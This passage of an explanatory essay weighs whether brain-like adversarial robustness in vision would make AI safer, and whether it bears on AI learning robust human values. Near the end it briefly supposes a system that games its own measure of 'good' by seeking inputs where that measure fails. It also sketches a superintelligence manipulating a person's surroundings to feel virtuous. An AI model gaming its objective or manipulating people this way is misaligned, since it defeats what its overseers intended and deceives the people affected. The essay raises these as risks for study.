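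The degree of robustness is the easiest target to specify, and adversarial training may already have matched the brain's level for single units in IT. But there is no reason to stop at that level. An engineer worried about attacks would want a machine to be more stable than a person, as long as it still responded when the content of the picture changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was provably stable but failed to respond to such changes.

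A human pattern of errors would make a machine easier to predict, because its users could guess which pictures might confuse it. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested don't have this pattern, however stable they are. Human-like errors would also make it harder for a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose the person and the machine each get 5% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases, and the person can catch the rest of the machine's mistakes. If they make exactly the same errors, the person catches none of them. A safety engineer may therefore prefer a machine whose errors are rare and easy for people to spot over one that makes human-like errors.

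The mechanism is the most valuable target because it might also protect against changes absent from training, such as fog or an unfamiliar angle, but it is also the least understood. To select the brain's useful properties, engineers need to know which ones produce robustness, and the work by Shao and colleagues shows how easy it is to choose wrongly. An engineer who trusted the correlation of 0.98 and trained a network to rely on the middle band would have made the network easier to attack.

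### What robust perception would protect

Mineault and colleagues argue that robust perception makes AI safer. Attackers can exploit adversarial inputs, sometimes without access to a system's internals, and this matters more as people use AI in sensitive settings. Mineault and colleagues also worry about situations that training never covered, such as a self-driving car meeting a child who runs into the street in a snowstorm, next to a broken traffic light. A machine that perceives the world as people do would also be less likely to misread instructions that rely on human perception.

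Robustness to faint perturbations is only part of the goal. The child in the snowstorm is an unusual scene, not a slightly altered photograph, and the experiments on IT with small perturbations don't show how to handle it. Other kinds of AI are vulnerable too. Mineault and colleagues cite successful attacks on language models and on a program that plays Go better than people. Copying the monkey visual system would do little to protect a language model from hostile text.

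Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet classifiers were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than standard networks with matching designs. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network got 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best standard network.

Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on how often attacks occur. Assuming the best standard CIFAR-10 network fails on every attacked picture, the most robust network gives more correct answers overall only if attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. Counting correct answers understates the danger of attacks, because an attacker can time a mistake to do the most harm. But where nobody has a motive to attack, the robust network would be wrong more often.

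Finally, a robot that recognizes every object in a room can still do harm if it has been given the wrong goal. Mineault and colleagues treat robustness as one part of safety, separate from specifying the right behaviour and from verifying that a system works as intended. Their proposal for sensory systems mainly addresses robustness.

### From visual concepts to values

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI safety, asks whether the result by Guo and colleagues makes it fairly easy to give AI human values. The commenter argues that the human cortex has much the same structure everywhere, so a person's concepts of "good" and "ethical" are probably about as robust as their concepts of "dog" and "snake". By this reasoning, if trained networks already match primates on visual concepts, a machine could learn moral concepts at least as robust as a human's.

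The thread later includes a gloomier interpretation of the same data, in which robust values are so hard to achieve that even people don't have them. The perturbations made one monkey's neurons respond to a dog as if it were a pressure gauge, though people saw no gauge in the image. On this view, a superintelligent machine might similarly arrange someone's surroundings to excite whatever parts of the brain detect virtue, so that the surroundings would feel deeply virtuous to that person and to nobody else.

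Both arguments go beyond the evidence. Attacks on single sites in one monkey don't show how stable even that monkey's concept of a dog is. Similar anatomy doesn't imply similar robustness either. Networks gained more robustness from scans of higher visual areas than from scans of V1, which suggests that areas with broadly similar structure can contribute differently to robustness.

Moral judgements also differ from judgements made at a glance. The monkey saw each image only briefly, and another comment in the thread predicts that it would answer correctly with more time. People can think about a moral question for days, ask for reasons and consult others. To measure how robust a concept of "good" is, an experimenter would need some equivalent of the L2 norm for the size of a change to a moral situation, and some agreed answer to identify mistakes. No such norm exists, and people often disagree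 about the answer.

Even if the analogy held, concepts as robust as a person's might not be robust enough for a powerful AI. Human concepts work well in ordinary life partly because nobody is using gradient search to find inputs that make them fail. A system that tries to maximize its own measure of "good" would search for the cases in which that measure is wrong. Salvatore and colleagues draw a similar warning from adversarial images. Good behaviour has to hold over an enormous range of possible inputs, and they think this may be harder to achieve for values than for perception, where researchers have not managed it in more than a decade.

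The thread also suggests aiming for what satisfies the median person in a group of 100, in the hope that individual weaknesses cancel out. This would work against perturbations that affect only one person. In vision, though, Gaziv and colleagues changed many people's answers in 2023 without fitting their perturbations to any of them, and averaging over a group would not remove a weakness that its members share.
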